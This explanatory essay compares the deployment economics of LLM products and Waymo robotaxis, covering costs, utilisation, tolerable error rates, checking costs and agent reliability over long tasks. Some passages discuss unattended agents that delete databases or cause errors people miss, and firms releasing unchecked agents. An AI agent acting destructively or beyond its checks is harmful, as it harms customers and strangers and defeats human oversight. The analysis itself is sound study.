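# Do large language model products have better deployment economics than self-driving cars, and what does that mean for how fast AI reaches users?

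## The two kinds of product and the claim about them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can continue almost any text plausibly. With further training, it can answer questions, write code or work through a task. An LLM product is a service built on an LLM and delivered as software, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or an agent. An agent carries out a task through many steps with little or no checking along the way. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. Both kinds of product are built with machine learning, and both impressed people in demonstrations before they had many customers.

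Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the US robotaxi market, provided 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*) and had about 4,000 cars that October (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by itself had more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to the company (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*).

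One explanation for the gap is deployment economics, meaning the costs and revenue of bringing a working system to more users, as distinct from inventing it. To judge this explanation, it helps to know what a provider must own, rent or staff before delivering one answer or one ride.

### One request and one ride

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the app sends the text to the provider's servers. Software there adds the earlier conversation and the provider's standing instructions, and usually screens the message for forbidden uses. The combined text then goes to a group of specialised data-centre chips, whose memory holds the model, a file of many billions of numbers. The chips process the whole text once, then produce the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, running through the model again for each token. The provider batches requests from different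 users, so each pass through the model produces a token for every conversation in the batch.

For that exchange, the provider needs a trained model, which took researchers, data and months of computing. It also needs a data centre with chips, network equipment, cooling and a large power supply. Serving software, an app, billing and some support staff are needed too. The user supplies the phone and the internet connection. A new user takes up a share of machines that may be on another continent, and the provider doesn't have to deliver anything to the user's street.

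An agent uses the same machinery for longer, because one instruction can set off many rounds of reading, searching and writing, and every round occupies chips. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, which it calls dots, to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that finds a price cut on a television the user has just bought, looks up the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

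Now suppose the same person orders a robotaxi. Dispatch software picks a free car inside the service area, and the car drives empty to the pickup point. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the street. Many times a second, a computer on board identifies the objects around the car, predicts where they will move, and chooses a path and a speed. This has to happen inside the car because a vehicle in traffic cannot wait for a distant server. When the car meets a situation it cannot resolve, remote staff help it. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that this happened about 4 times per 100 rides in California in the third quarter of 2026. The car serves one party for the whole trip, and after the drop-off it heads for another rider, waits, or returns to a depot, where workers charge, clean and inspect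 it.

The driving software corresponds to the trained model, and it too costs almost nothing to copy. But wherever the service operates, it also needs cars with sensors and computers, a depot with chargers, mechanics, insurance and a permit. In October 2026, Waymo (2026) described how a new version of its Ojai vehicle enters service: a plant in Mesa, Arizona, increases production, the cars go through road tests, and some weeks later they start carrying riders, in three cities at first. Stumpf points out in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that more cars also require more teleoperators. Waymo also could not take its service to Sacramento and San Diego until the California Public Utilities Commission gave its approval in August 2026.

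### The cost terms

The examples here use invented round numbers unless they name a source.

A *fixed cost* does not grow with the number of uses. If a developer spends $100 million to train a model, that comes to $100 per user with a million users and $1 per user with a hundred million. A *marginal cost* is the extra cost of one more use: half a cent of chip time and electricity for one more answer, or $5 of charging, cleaning and staff time for one more ride. Put together, the average cost of a use is

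average cost = F / N + c

where F is the fixed cost, N the number of uses and c the marginal cost. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero for both products, since driving software spreads over many rides just as a model spreads over many answers. A lasting difference between them has to sit in c.

*Capital expenditure*, money spent on long-lived equipment, complicates c. A $100,000 car that gives 20 rides a day for five years provides 36,500 rides, so the car costs $2.74 per ride. While the car has idle hours, one more ride adds almost nothing to capital expenditure. Once every car is busy, one more ride at that hour requires another car. The same is true of chips, so the marginal cost of either product depends on whether there is spare capacity.

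*Utilisation* is the share of a car's or chip's available time or miles spent on paid work. If the car in the example gives 10 rides a day instead of 20, the car's price per ride doubles to $5.48. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, so its utilisation by distance was about 52%.

*Inference* means running a trained model to answer requests. Training a chatbot takes months of computing, while using it to suggest a recipe takes a few seconds of inference. A robotaxi also runs inference, on a computer that serves only that car.

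*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. A $20 monthly subscription that costs $8 in inference and support has a gross margin of 60%. The company may still lose money after paying for research and the next training run.

### What Patel claimed and what Karpathy granted

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, had been using self-driving as a guide to how slowly capable AI agents would arrive. In the October 2025 podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the host Dwarkesh Patel argued that the two differ in capital expenditure. Serving another copy of a model costs something, but running a session is cheap, the developer can spread the large expense of training over all later use, and adding a copy costs far less than building another car. In his view, this made the economics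 of wider deployment "much more favorable" for language models.

Karpathy agreed. "Bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world," he said, using the million as a figure of speech. Because people can change software very quickly, he expected industry to adapt much faster too. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that robotaxis were uneconomical so far because of the cost of running and maintaining each car and the capital cost of the whole operation, though he added that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo.

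He agreed, but had reservations about "all the rest of it", meaning what society thinks of the technology, how the law treats it and how anyone insures it. He asked what the LLM equivalent would be of protesters immobilising a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet, and of the remote worker whom passengers never see. Cheaper chips do little about any of these problems, and he expected LLM products to run into versions of all of them.

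He agrees that bits are easier, but only if one stays in the realm of bits. A chatbot that drafts a letter stays there, but for the purposes of law and insurance, an agent that requests refunds or writes code that a hospital will run does not, even though its marginal cost is still mostly chip time.

Patel's wording also needs some correction, because a copy of a large model fills the memory of an expensive server, which can cost more than a car. The comparison still works because many users share the server. A hypothetical $400,000 server that completes five answers a second, around the clock, for four years would produce about 630 million answers. Its price works out to well under a tenth of a cent per answer, compared with $2.74 a ride for the $100,000 car above. This ratio somewhat overstates the LLM product's advantage, because a ride sells for far more than an answer. The advantage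 shrinks further when one request requires a long chain of computing. An agent task equal to a thousand answers would use about 63 cents of the server's price. Patel allowed for this when he made his claim depend on "how inference scaling goes", that is, on how much computing developers end up using for each answer.

The history of self-driving supports the claim less than it seems to. Karpathy dates the first demonstrations to the 1980s, and recalls a perfect Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. Much of the time since then went into making the technology work, which would have been necessary even if the cars had been cheaper. Patel himself raised a version of this point, the view that a large part of those years went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide. Bringing AI into a new field should then be like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which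 is hard but not a ten-year job. Karpathy was not convinced that language models provide so much of what is needed. If that view is right, though, LLM products spread quickly partly because the hard research came first, and cheap copies explain less of their speed.

### Three claims in one

"Better deployment economics" bundles together three claims that could each be true or false without the others.

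The first, about cost structure, is that one more use of an LLM product costs less, relative to what it earns, than one more robotaxi ride, and that a provider can add capacity faster. Theory can help work out what follows from a given set of costs, but the costs themselves have to come from company accounts and regulatory filings, which have gaps. Alphabet reports Waymo's results inside a division called Other Bets, which took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. Both figures include the division's other ventures, so they don't show how much Waymo itself earned or lost. California's filings include detailed counts of miles and rides but no cost per ride, and Hubbard notes that they don't show why the empty miles rose. An LLM company's gross margin depends on what it counts as a direct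 cost, and people could easily disagree about whether to include the inference it gives away to free users. The evidence on expansion plans is weaker still. The plan for 20,000 Waymo cars by the end of 2027, reported in Reuters' *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (2026), comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The two kinds of product also differ in how many mistakes are acceptable. The *tolerable error rate* is the highest rate of mistakes at which a product is still worth using. It depends heavily on *checking cost*, the time or money a person spends catching mistakes before they do harm. Someone who reads a drafted email before sending it can tolerate many errors, but a passenger in the back seat of a robotaxi can't catch the car's mistakes in time. The claim is therefore that LLM products can be sold at a level of reliability too low for a robotaxi,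 and it weakens wherever people stop checking. Crash records can test the robotaxi half of the claim, but deaths are so rare that estimating their rate reliably takes a very large number of miles. Tests of language models measure error rates on chosen questions, but not how many errors users catch or how much harm the rest do.

The third is *time to value*, the delay before a product yields a benefit. It differs for the developer, who wants revenue, the user, who wants a task done, and the employer, who wants output per worker to rise. A robotaxi passenger gets the whole benefit by the end of the first ride. A chatbot user may benefit within a minute, while the user's employer may wait years for the benefit to show up in the accounts, if it ever does. Experiments can isolate a tool's effect on a particular task, but newer models replace the ones tested within months. Surveys cover more people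 and kinds of work, but they rely on what respondents believe about their own time.

Rollout histories are relevant to all three claims. They show how fast each product spread, but they cannot by themselves show how much cost, error, law and the state of the research each contributed, because these all changed together. Laws and permits can show which duties companies had, and incident reports can show what companies disclosed. If there are few reports, the product may be safe, or the duty to report may be weak.

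### Cheap to spread, profitable, safe

A product can be cheap to distribute and still lose money. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, or about one in twelve. The rest pay no subscription, but answering their questions still uses chips.

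The total cost can be large even when the cost per user is low. Alphabet's capital expenditure reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier, and most of it went on servers, network equipment and data centres for AI, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (2026). Waymo raised $21 billion over the year to October, through a $5 billion loan and a $16 billion investment round announced in February, partly to pay for more cars (Waymo, 2026). Alphabet's capital expenditure in three months was therefore more than twice what its robotaxi company raised in most of a year. The comparison is rough, and some of Alphabet's equipment serves search and cloud customers. Still, language model products depend on a very large amount of physical equipment, and Patel's claim holds only because so many users share it.

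Safety is another separate matter, and cheap copying can reduce it. A fleet of 4,000 cars limits how many people a driving fault can affect, and the operator can withdraw part of the service, as Waymo did in 2026 when it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. A language model provider can also withdraw a faulty model, probably faster. But at ChatGPT's present size, a fault that harms one weekly user in a million would harm 1,200 people in the first week.

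## What theory predicts about cost, error and the speed of deployment

The average cost per use, F / N + c, depends partly on how much work each new car or server can take on once the existing ones are busy. Figures without a named source are invented.

### Shared chips and single cars

A server can take requests from anywhere, while a car can only pick up people near it. Suppose each of three regions needs 100 machines at its busiest hour and 20 for the rest of the day, and the busy hours fall at different times. Three separate robotaxi fleets would need 300 cars in total. One shared pool of servers would need 140 machines, enough for one region's peak and the quiet hours of the other two.

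Pooling also reduces the spare capacity needed for random swings in demand. If n requests are in progress on average and arrive independently, the number typically varies by about √n, so covering a swing of twice that size takes spare capacity of 2/√n of the average. That is 40% for a neighbourhood with 25 rides under way and 2% for a pool handling 10,000 chatbot requests. Real requests often arrive together, because rain makes many people want a taxi at once and whole schools have homework due on the same evening, but the larger pool still needs proportionally less spare capacity.

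Some computing is also cheaper if it can be delayed. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on running reliable services, describes storage clusters that let requests queue and cost perhaps 10–50% as much as clusters that must respond at once. An LLM provider can likewise charge less for work it processes overnight. A self-driving taxi service has less room to do this, because few commuters would accept a ride home hours late, even at half price.

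Chips can also switch tasks, which makes building ahead of demand less risky. If a chatbot attracts fewer users than expected, the same chips can run coding agents or train the next model. A surplus robotaxi can move to another city, but only if the company has a depot and a permit there. This suggests that LLM providers will build early and in bulk, while robotaxi companies will expand city by city. Whether either recovers its investment depends on actual costs, which have to be checked in company accounts and filings.

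### The tolerable error rate

Suppose that one use of a product is worth v dollars when it goes right and nothing when it goes wrong. It costs c either way, and an error causes a further loss of L. If a share q of uses goes wrong, the average gain per use is

(1 − q)v − qL − c

Setting this to zero and solving for q gives the tolerable error rate when nobody checks the output:

q* = (v − c) / (v + L)

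Here are three invented cases.

| Use | Value v | Marginal cost c | Loss per error L | Tolerable error rate q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email draft | $2 | $0.02 | $5 | about 28% |
| Robotaxi ride | $20 | $15 | $1 million | about 5 in a million |
| Unattended agent with access to live systems | $50 | $5 | $1 million | about 1 in 22,000 |

The email tool can botch more than a quarter of its drafts and still be worth using, while the robotaxi can make no more than one serious mistake in 200,000 rides. Cheap computing explains little of this difference. If the email tool cost nothing to run, its tolerable error rate would rise only from 28.3% to 28.6%. A robotaxi with no running costs would still have to keep serious mistakes below 20 per million rides. The tolerable rate depends almost entirely on the size of the loss from a mistake, so a product can have an excellent cost structure and still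 have very little room for error.

The agent is in that position. It may run on the same chips and even the same model as the email tool, but its error rate has to be about 6,000 times lower because it works unsupervised and can delete a customer database.

For cars, even this formula is too lenient. Steven Shladover, an engineer who has studied transport technology for over 50 years, reports in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that a fatal crash happens about once in 3.6 million hours of US driving. With 15-minute rides, that is one in about 14 million rides. If a fatal crash costs the operator $10 million, then under the formula it breaks even at one in 2 million rides, about seven times the rate for human drivers. Regulators would probably not accept that.

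The formula also assumes that whoever decides to release the product pays for its errors. A company that expects to pay only a hundredth of the agent's $1 million loss will use $10,000 in the formula and accept an error in about 1 of 220 tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this problem. In the model, it is rational for each firm to release unchecked agents, though much of the harm falls on others. The model can't show how often firms behave this way, but the incentive follows from the arithmetic above.

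Products can also decline to act. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) scores each query by adding up its computing cost, a price for every second of delay, a price for an error and a price for giving no answer. A model should decline when the chance of an error times its price exceeds the price of declining. When a chatbot declines, the user is usually only mildly annoyed. A robotaxi can pull over and wait for remote assistance, but stopping halfway across a junction is dangerous.

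### Paying someone to check

Checking is worthwhile when

q × s × A > k

where q is the error rate, s the share of errors the checker catches, A the loss avoided per caught error and k the checking cost. Say that reading a draft takes 25 cents' worth of someone's time, catches 80% of errors and saves $5 each time. With errors in 10% of drafts, the reading saves 40 cents on average, so it pays.

If a better model halves the error rate to 5%, reading a draft saves only 20 cents, less than it costs, so a sensible user stops reading. The share of drafts sent with an error then rises from 2% to 5%. The user is still better off, because reading and errors together used to cost 35 cents per draft and errors alone now cost 25 cents, but the people who receive the emails may not be. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the general case, in which a worker chooses how much to delegate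 and how hard to check, and finds that abrupt switches in behaviour are typical when checking has a cost.

If the checker throws out the bad drafts, the tolerable error rate becomes (v − c − k) / (v + (1 − s)L). For the email tool, the tolerable rate rises from 28% to about 58%. For the agent, a reviewer who costs $20 per task and catches 90% of errors raises the rate from 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 4,000. Checking is a large advantage for LLM products, and the provider often pays nothing for it because users check the output themselves.

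A robotaxi company might pay $25 an hour for a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over when the software errs. At two rides an hour, that adds $12.50 to the cost of a ride that otherwise costs $15 and sells for $20. The driver may be well worth the wage as a safety measure. If the software makes a $1 million mistake once in 20,000 rides, catching 90% of those mistakes saves an average of $45 a ride. But the ride still loses $7.50, and the company pays the same wage as an ordinary taxi company while also paying for lidar.

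The company must therefore either manage without a checker or make checking cheaper. Remote assistance lets one worker help many cars, but only when a car detects that it is in difficulty and has time to wait. Software can also do some of the checking. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard system that tests every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws.

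Catalini and colleagues argue that chat, images and short pieces of code found a mass market first because people can judge the output in seconds. That is plausible, but those products were also cheap to run and rarely did much damage, so the order in which products arrived can't show how much easy checking mattered. The explanation also implies that the advantage shrinks as agents take on longer tasks, because checking their work takes expert time, which doesn't get cheaper as computing does.

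The share of errors that people catch can also shrink. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. They found that people reading its long record of steps missed small errors with serious effects. A person who has read 500 correct summaries is unlikely to read the next one closely, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate number of rare faults.

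Auditors, who measure how far to trust a model, also need more hand-marked answers as it improves. *The Verification Tax* (2026) gives a formula for how precisely an auditor can test whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The formula implies that when the error rate halves, the auditor needs about four times as many answers to detect a mismatch as small as the new error rate.

### Nines and demonstrations

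Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving is a "march of nines" in which each nine takes the same amount of work. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and recalled that the team at Tesla got through two or three in about five years.

Taken literally, that is about two years per nine. Going from 90% reliability to the ride's 5 errors in a million takes 4.3 more nines, or about 7 to 11 years. The unattended agent needs 3.3 more. The email tool is good enough before it reaches 90%. The years are only an illustration, because they rest on Karpathy's loose recollection and he didn't specify what counts as one trial.

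Equal work per nine is also a rule of thumb. Google warns that an improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before it. That warning is about keeping services online, where spare machines are a large expense, so it may not apply to a model's mistakes. Google also compares the cost of each nine with its value, a method that applies to models too. In its example, a service with $1 million in revenue gains just $900 by going from 99.9% to 99.99% availability.

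In the invented cases, each additional nine of reliability is worth the fall in the error rate times (v + L). For the email tool, going from 99% to 99.9% is worth about 6 cents a draft, and the nine after that about 0.6 cents. For the robotaxi, going from 99.99% to 99.999% is worth $90 a ride. A developer of email tools can reasonably release early and fix things later, though the case for doing so is less simple at large scale, because 0.6 cents a draft comes to $6 million a month over a billion monthly drafts.

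Proving reliability takes time too. To be 95% sure that a failure rate is below q, a tester needs about 3/q trials without a failure when q is small. For the self-driving car, that means 600,000 rides. For the email tool, an exact calculation gives about nine drafts, which someone can read in minutes. One perfect ride, like the one Karpathy took around Palo Alto in about 2014, rules out only failure rates above 95% at the same confidence level.

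Cost structure and error tolerance affect each other. Ten cars that each give 20 rides a day need more than eight years to complete 600,000 rides, while 4,000 cars need about a week. A new robotaxi company therefore needs a large fleet to quickly gather the evidence that would justify building one. Waymo covers part of the gap by simulating tens of billions of miles, but says nothing replaces miles driven with nobody in the car. A chatbot company gets its trials free from users.

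The gap between demonstration and product also exists in office work. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested 72 combinations of model, setup and document task, using tasks that financial firms do every day. To pass as a demonstration, a combination had to get one case right once. To pass for production, it had to be at least 99% accurate, give the same output each time, quote passages that exist and express more confidence when it was right than when it was wrong. Fifty-seven combinations passed as demonstrations and 32 passed for production.

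Ahuja also estimated how much of the output a person would have to review to keep remaining errors below 1%. When tools gave no indication of confidence, a person would have to review everything. Asking for sources and a confidence level reduced the share to 49%, and errors stayed below the limit in 17 of 20 cases. Having the model check its own work in a second pass reduced the share to 44%, but took about twice as long and kept errors below the limit in 16 cases. The experiment is small and the production standard is one practitioner's view, but it provides the review share, which a buyer needs to estimate k.

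### Long tasks

An agent has to complete many steps in sequence. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of success falls below half at 69 steps and is 37% at 100 steps.

By the same formula, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing from 69 to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that small gains on short tests, which can look like stagnation, may multiply the length of task an agent can finish. That helps explain how agents could go from disappointing to useful quite suddenly.

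Agents also repair some of their errors. If the agent above notices and fixes 80% of its errors, its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. But agents can fail to correct an error even when evidence of it is available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study looked only at failures, so it doesn't measure how many errors agents repair in runs that succeed.

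Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that it does. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would then have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Under that model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about 3.1 times shorter than those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, found they were 4 to 6 times shorter. Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and concluded that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

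That conclusion may not follow either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve, because the hard tasks fail early and the easy ones last. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy even on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. Longer inputs accounted for the largest part of the effect. For these models, pⁿ overestimated success on long tasks when p was measured on short ones.

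The practical question for deployment is how long a task an agent can finish 99% of the time. Ord compared two curves that fit METR's data about equally well, and one gives a length 20 times shorter than the other. Because the estimates are so far apart, they are of very little use to a company deciding whether to leave an agent unattended.

### Average scores and worst cases

In 2022 Alyssa Vance argued that AI had advanced faster on tests than on roads because tests reward average performance, while driving requires a system to match people's worst-case performance. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion. The best models get about 99.9% right on a well-known test of reading handwritten digits, but its 10,000 images are too few to measure reliability close to a human driver's.

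The 10 billion figure is shaky, and Vance presented it as a rough estimate. It includes only the decisions that kill someone. People constantly make bad decisions at the wheel, but brakes, seat belts and other drivers' reactions keep nearly all of them from being fatal, as they would for a robotaxi. Shladover's figure works out to one fatal crash per 14 million 15-minute rides.

The argument still holds after the correction because rare events add up. Suppose that one ride in 1,000 meets something odd, like a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way, and that the car mishandles one in ten of these. Even if it drives perfectly the rest of the time, its error rate is 1 in 10,000. That is about 20 times the tolerable rate for a car, although an email tool with the same weakness would still sell well. More practice on ordinary streets would raise the car's average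 score but not reduce these errors.

### Is software more forgiving?

Karpathy thinks people exaggerate the difference between driving and software. He told Patel that a mistake in production code can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers, and that "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be." He exempted vibe coding, where someone has a model write a program for fun or as a quick experiment. Patel suggested that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years. A coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make its first serious mistake much sooner, because coding agents produce so much.

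The example of the invented agent supports Karpathy, since the agent's tolerable error rate is only about nine times the robotaxi's. But software companies can often shrink the loss. Google describes trying a new release on a small part of its traffic first, which engineers call canarying. If only 1% of users get a faulty release before engineers withdraw it, a $1 million loss becomes $10,000, and the tolerable rate rises to about 1 in 220, this time because the harm is smaller. By contrast, there is "no click reboot or reload or refresh" in physical AI, says Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

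But withdrawing a release doesn't bring back leaked records. Google distinguishes between a fault that stops profile pictures from loading and one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The second would justify shutting down the service. Karpathy is right about software whose mistakes can't be undone, but not all software is like that.

Karpathy has since become much more impressed with agents. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports his view that they crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, two months after he had called for patience. This is evidence against slow, steady progress, since one generation of models apparently brought a large improvement. It is weaker evidence against his point about losses, because programmers can test and review code before anyone relies on it.

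### What general models can do for a car

Waymo's practice partly supports Patel's suggestion that general models now supply the perception and common sense a car needs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that one component, trained with Google's Gemini, helps the car interpret rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the component can prompt the car to turn around even if the lane beside the fire is clear. But in its August 2026 account, Waymo finds that such models are too slow for real-time control and have poor spatial reasoning.

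Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that there is no AI shortcut to safe self-driving. Waymo has an interest in saying so because it has spent more than 15 years developing its technology without one. Axios notes that rapid advances could still prove the company wrong. Rivals such as Tesla and Wayve are betting on single networks that turn sensor data directly into steering.

*DrivingBench* (2026) let general models drive a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while the models computed their next command. The median gap between a model's previous action and its next driving command was 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra and 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. At 50 km/h, a car would travel nearly 70 metres during Astra's median gap.

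Models built for driving are far quicker. *FlashDrive* (2026) cut the response time of a driving model that reasons before it acts from 704 to 155 milliseconds, which reduced the distance the car travels before responding from about 10 metres to 2. *AUGUstus* (2026) reached 83 milliseconds on a real vehicle, or about a metre of travel, partly by leaving out written reasoning. A 166-token explanation would have taken about 4.5 seconds. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, says that safety-critical use requires a response in under 50 milliseconds and that this requirement is unmet. Waymo was already carrying passengers by then, so the requirement applies to this family of models and doesn't rule out driverless cars.

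The time limit also restricts the size of the model. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that don't fit in the car, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. A chatbot company that gets a hard question can run the model for ten minutes on a hundred chips and charge for it. A robotaxi can use only the computer in its boot, and replacing that computer means a workshop visit for every car in the fleet. The time limit therefore makes the error rate harder and more expensive to lower. Karpathy broadly agreed with Patel about this, but added that large-scale office work would have time limits too.

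### Slow where mistakes are costly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them all take time. They argue that this process is slowest in safety-critical work. They compare self-driving with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. Both improve in a loop, where better performance brings better data. AlphaZero's loop took hours because a lost game harms no one, while self-driving's took more than two decades because each round could be only a little bigger than the last without endangering people.

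They also looked at about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution can be sensible. It did well in its developer's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases.

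Narayanan and Kapoor's case that AI will spread slowly is strongest where a regulator or a hospital requires proof. They claim only that errors in less consequential uses, such as an agent that books travel, are costly enough to make learning on the job awkward. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay hostile to their view, accepts that there is a gap between capability and reliability and that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields. It objects that they use such valid points to play down how large AI's effects will be.

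The model of Catalini and colleagues poses a more serious challenge: in it, competition pushes firms to release agents that nobody can afford to check. Both accounts treat the error rate the same way but differ on who bears the losses. If the company bears them, through a court, an insurer or a suspended permit, costly mistakes slow deployment. If strangers bear them, the company has little reason to wait, and a low marginal cost lets it expand use quickly. Accuracy alone won't keep the harm down in that case. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications: if AI triples the number it receives while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

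## What company and regulatory data show about the cost of a robotaxi ride

Waymo doesn't publish the cost of a ride, so it has to be estimated from its components. Some of the component figures come from Waymo, California's regulator and Alphabet's accounts. Others are analysts' estimates, and a few, such as depot rent, are close to guesswork. Assumptions are identified in the calculations below.

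### Rides and miles per car

In early November 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 cars and gave more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Sacra's *Waymo*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies. That is about 18 rides per car per day. In February, Waymo's *Advice, not control* reported 3,000 cars and over 400,000 rides a week, or about 19 rides per car per day. Both ride counts are minimums, so the small fall may not be real, but there is no sign that cars get busier as the fleet grows. Rides per car may also differ greatly between cities, but Waymo does not disclose the size of its local fleets, as Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*.

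Many of the costs are fixed for each car and, at the present rate, are spread over about 6,500 rides a year.

According to California's filings, Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the state in the third quarter of 2026 and drove 33.3 million miles, or 8.2 miles per ride. The average trip with a passenger was 4.25 miles, so the cars drove another 3.9 miles empty for each ride. Hubbard's percentages imply that a ride took about 6.7 miles of driving in the previous quarter, including 2.8 empty miles.

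Hubbard suggests three possible reasons for the increase. The fleet may have grown faster than demand during a weak July and August, Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new territory, or it may have distributed them poorly while returning to the freeways. Preparing for new territory is an investment, and poor distribution should correct itself. Excess cars would be more worrying, since Waymo is buying thousands more. Matthew Raifman had earlier found that the share of miles with a passenger rose from 45% to about 58% as the service matured. That share has since fallen to 52%, so growth does not reliably improve utilisation.

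### The price of the car

Waymo's two main vehicles are the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric car that Waymo fits with its own equipment, and the newer Ojai, a van that the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr builds for robotaxi service. Waymo opened the Ojai to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

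Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radar units for the system in the Ojai, at a "significantly reduced cost", but the company does not disclose the price. The dollar figures all come from outside the company. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates the cost of the Ojai at roughly $125,000 and the Jaguar at about $200,000, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*.

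The same article also reports that the bare Zeekr vehicle costs around $38,000 and that the driving hardware should cost less than $20,000. Together, they cost less than about $58,000, under half of Morgan Stanley's total. The gap is in the driverless equipment, for which Morgan Stanley allows about $85,000, according to Molla's *What Waymo's new van means for Tesla*. The lower equipment figure may cover only parts, while the higher one may include fitting and testing them, but neither article confirms this.

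Other estimates don't help much. Sacra estimates that an equipped car costs $80,000 or more, and Live in the Future repeats figures of $50,000 and $75,000 for the Ojai. *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here*, a blog post with an itemized budget, allows $10,000 for sensors, a number it calls "basically made up".

Depreciation spreads the price of a car over its working life. If a car lasts five years and gives 32,500 rides, depreciation per ride is $6.15 for a $200,000 Jaguar, $3.85 for a $125,000 Ojai and $1.78 for a $58,000 Ojai. These figures also depend on how long the car lasts. Waymo's February figures of 3,000 cars and over four million miles a week imply about 69,000 miles per car per year, or almost 350,000 miles over five years, which few private cars reach. If the car wore out after three years, depreciation on the $125,000 Ojai would be $6.41 a ride.

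Trade policy also affects the price. Zeekr ships the vehicles from Ningbo to Arizona, and the United States charges a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars. The Next Web reports that the tariff applies to a stripped-down body worth $10,000 to $20,000. Spread over five years of rides, the tariff adds 30 to 60 cents to each one. Waymo can bear that increase, but a ban on Chinese vehicles would force it to find a new manufacturer.

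### Power, cleaning and insurance

An Uber driver usually pays for the car, fuel and insurance, and cleans the back seat without separate pay. A robotaxi company doesn't pay a driver, but it has to cover all of these costs, including the cleaning.

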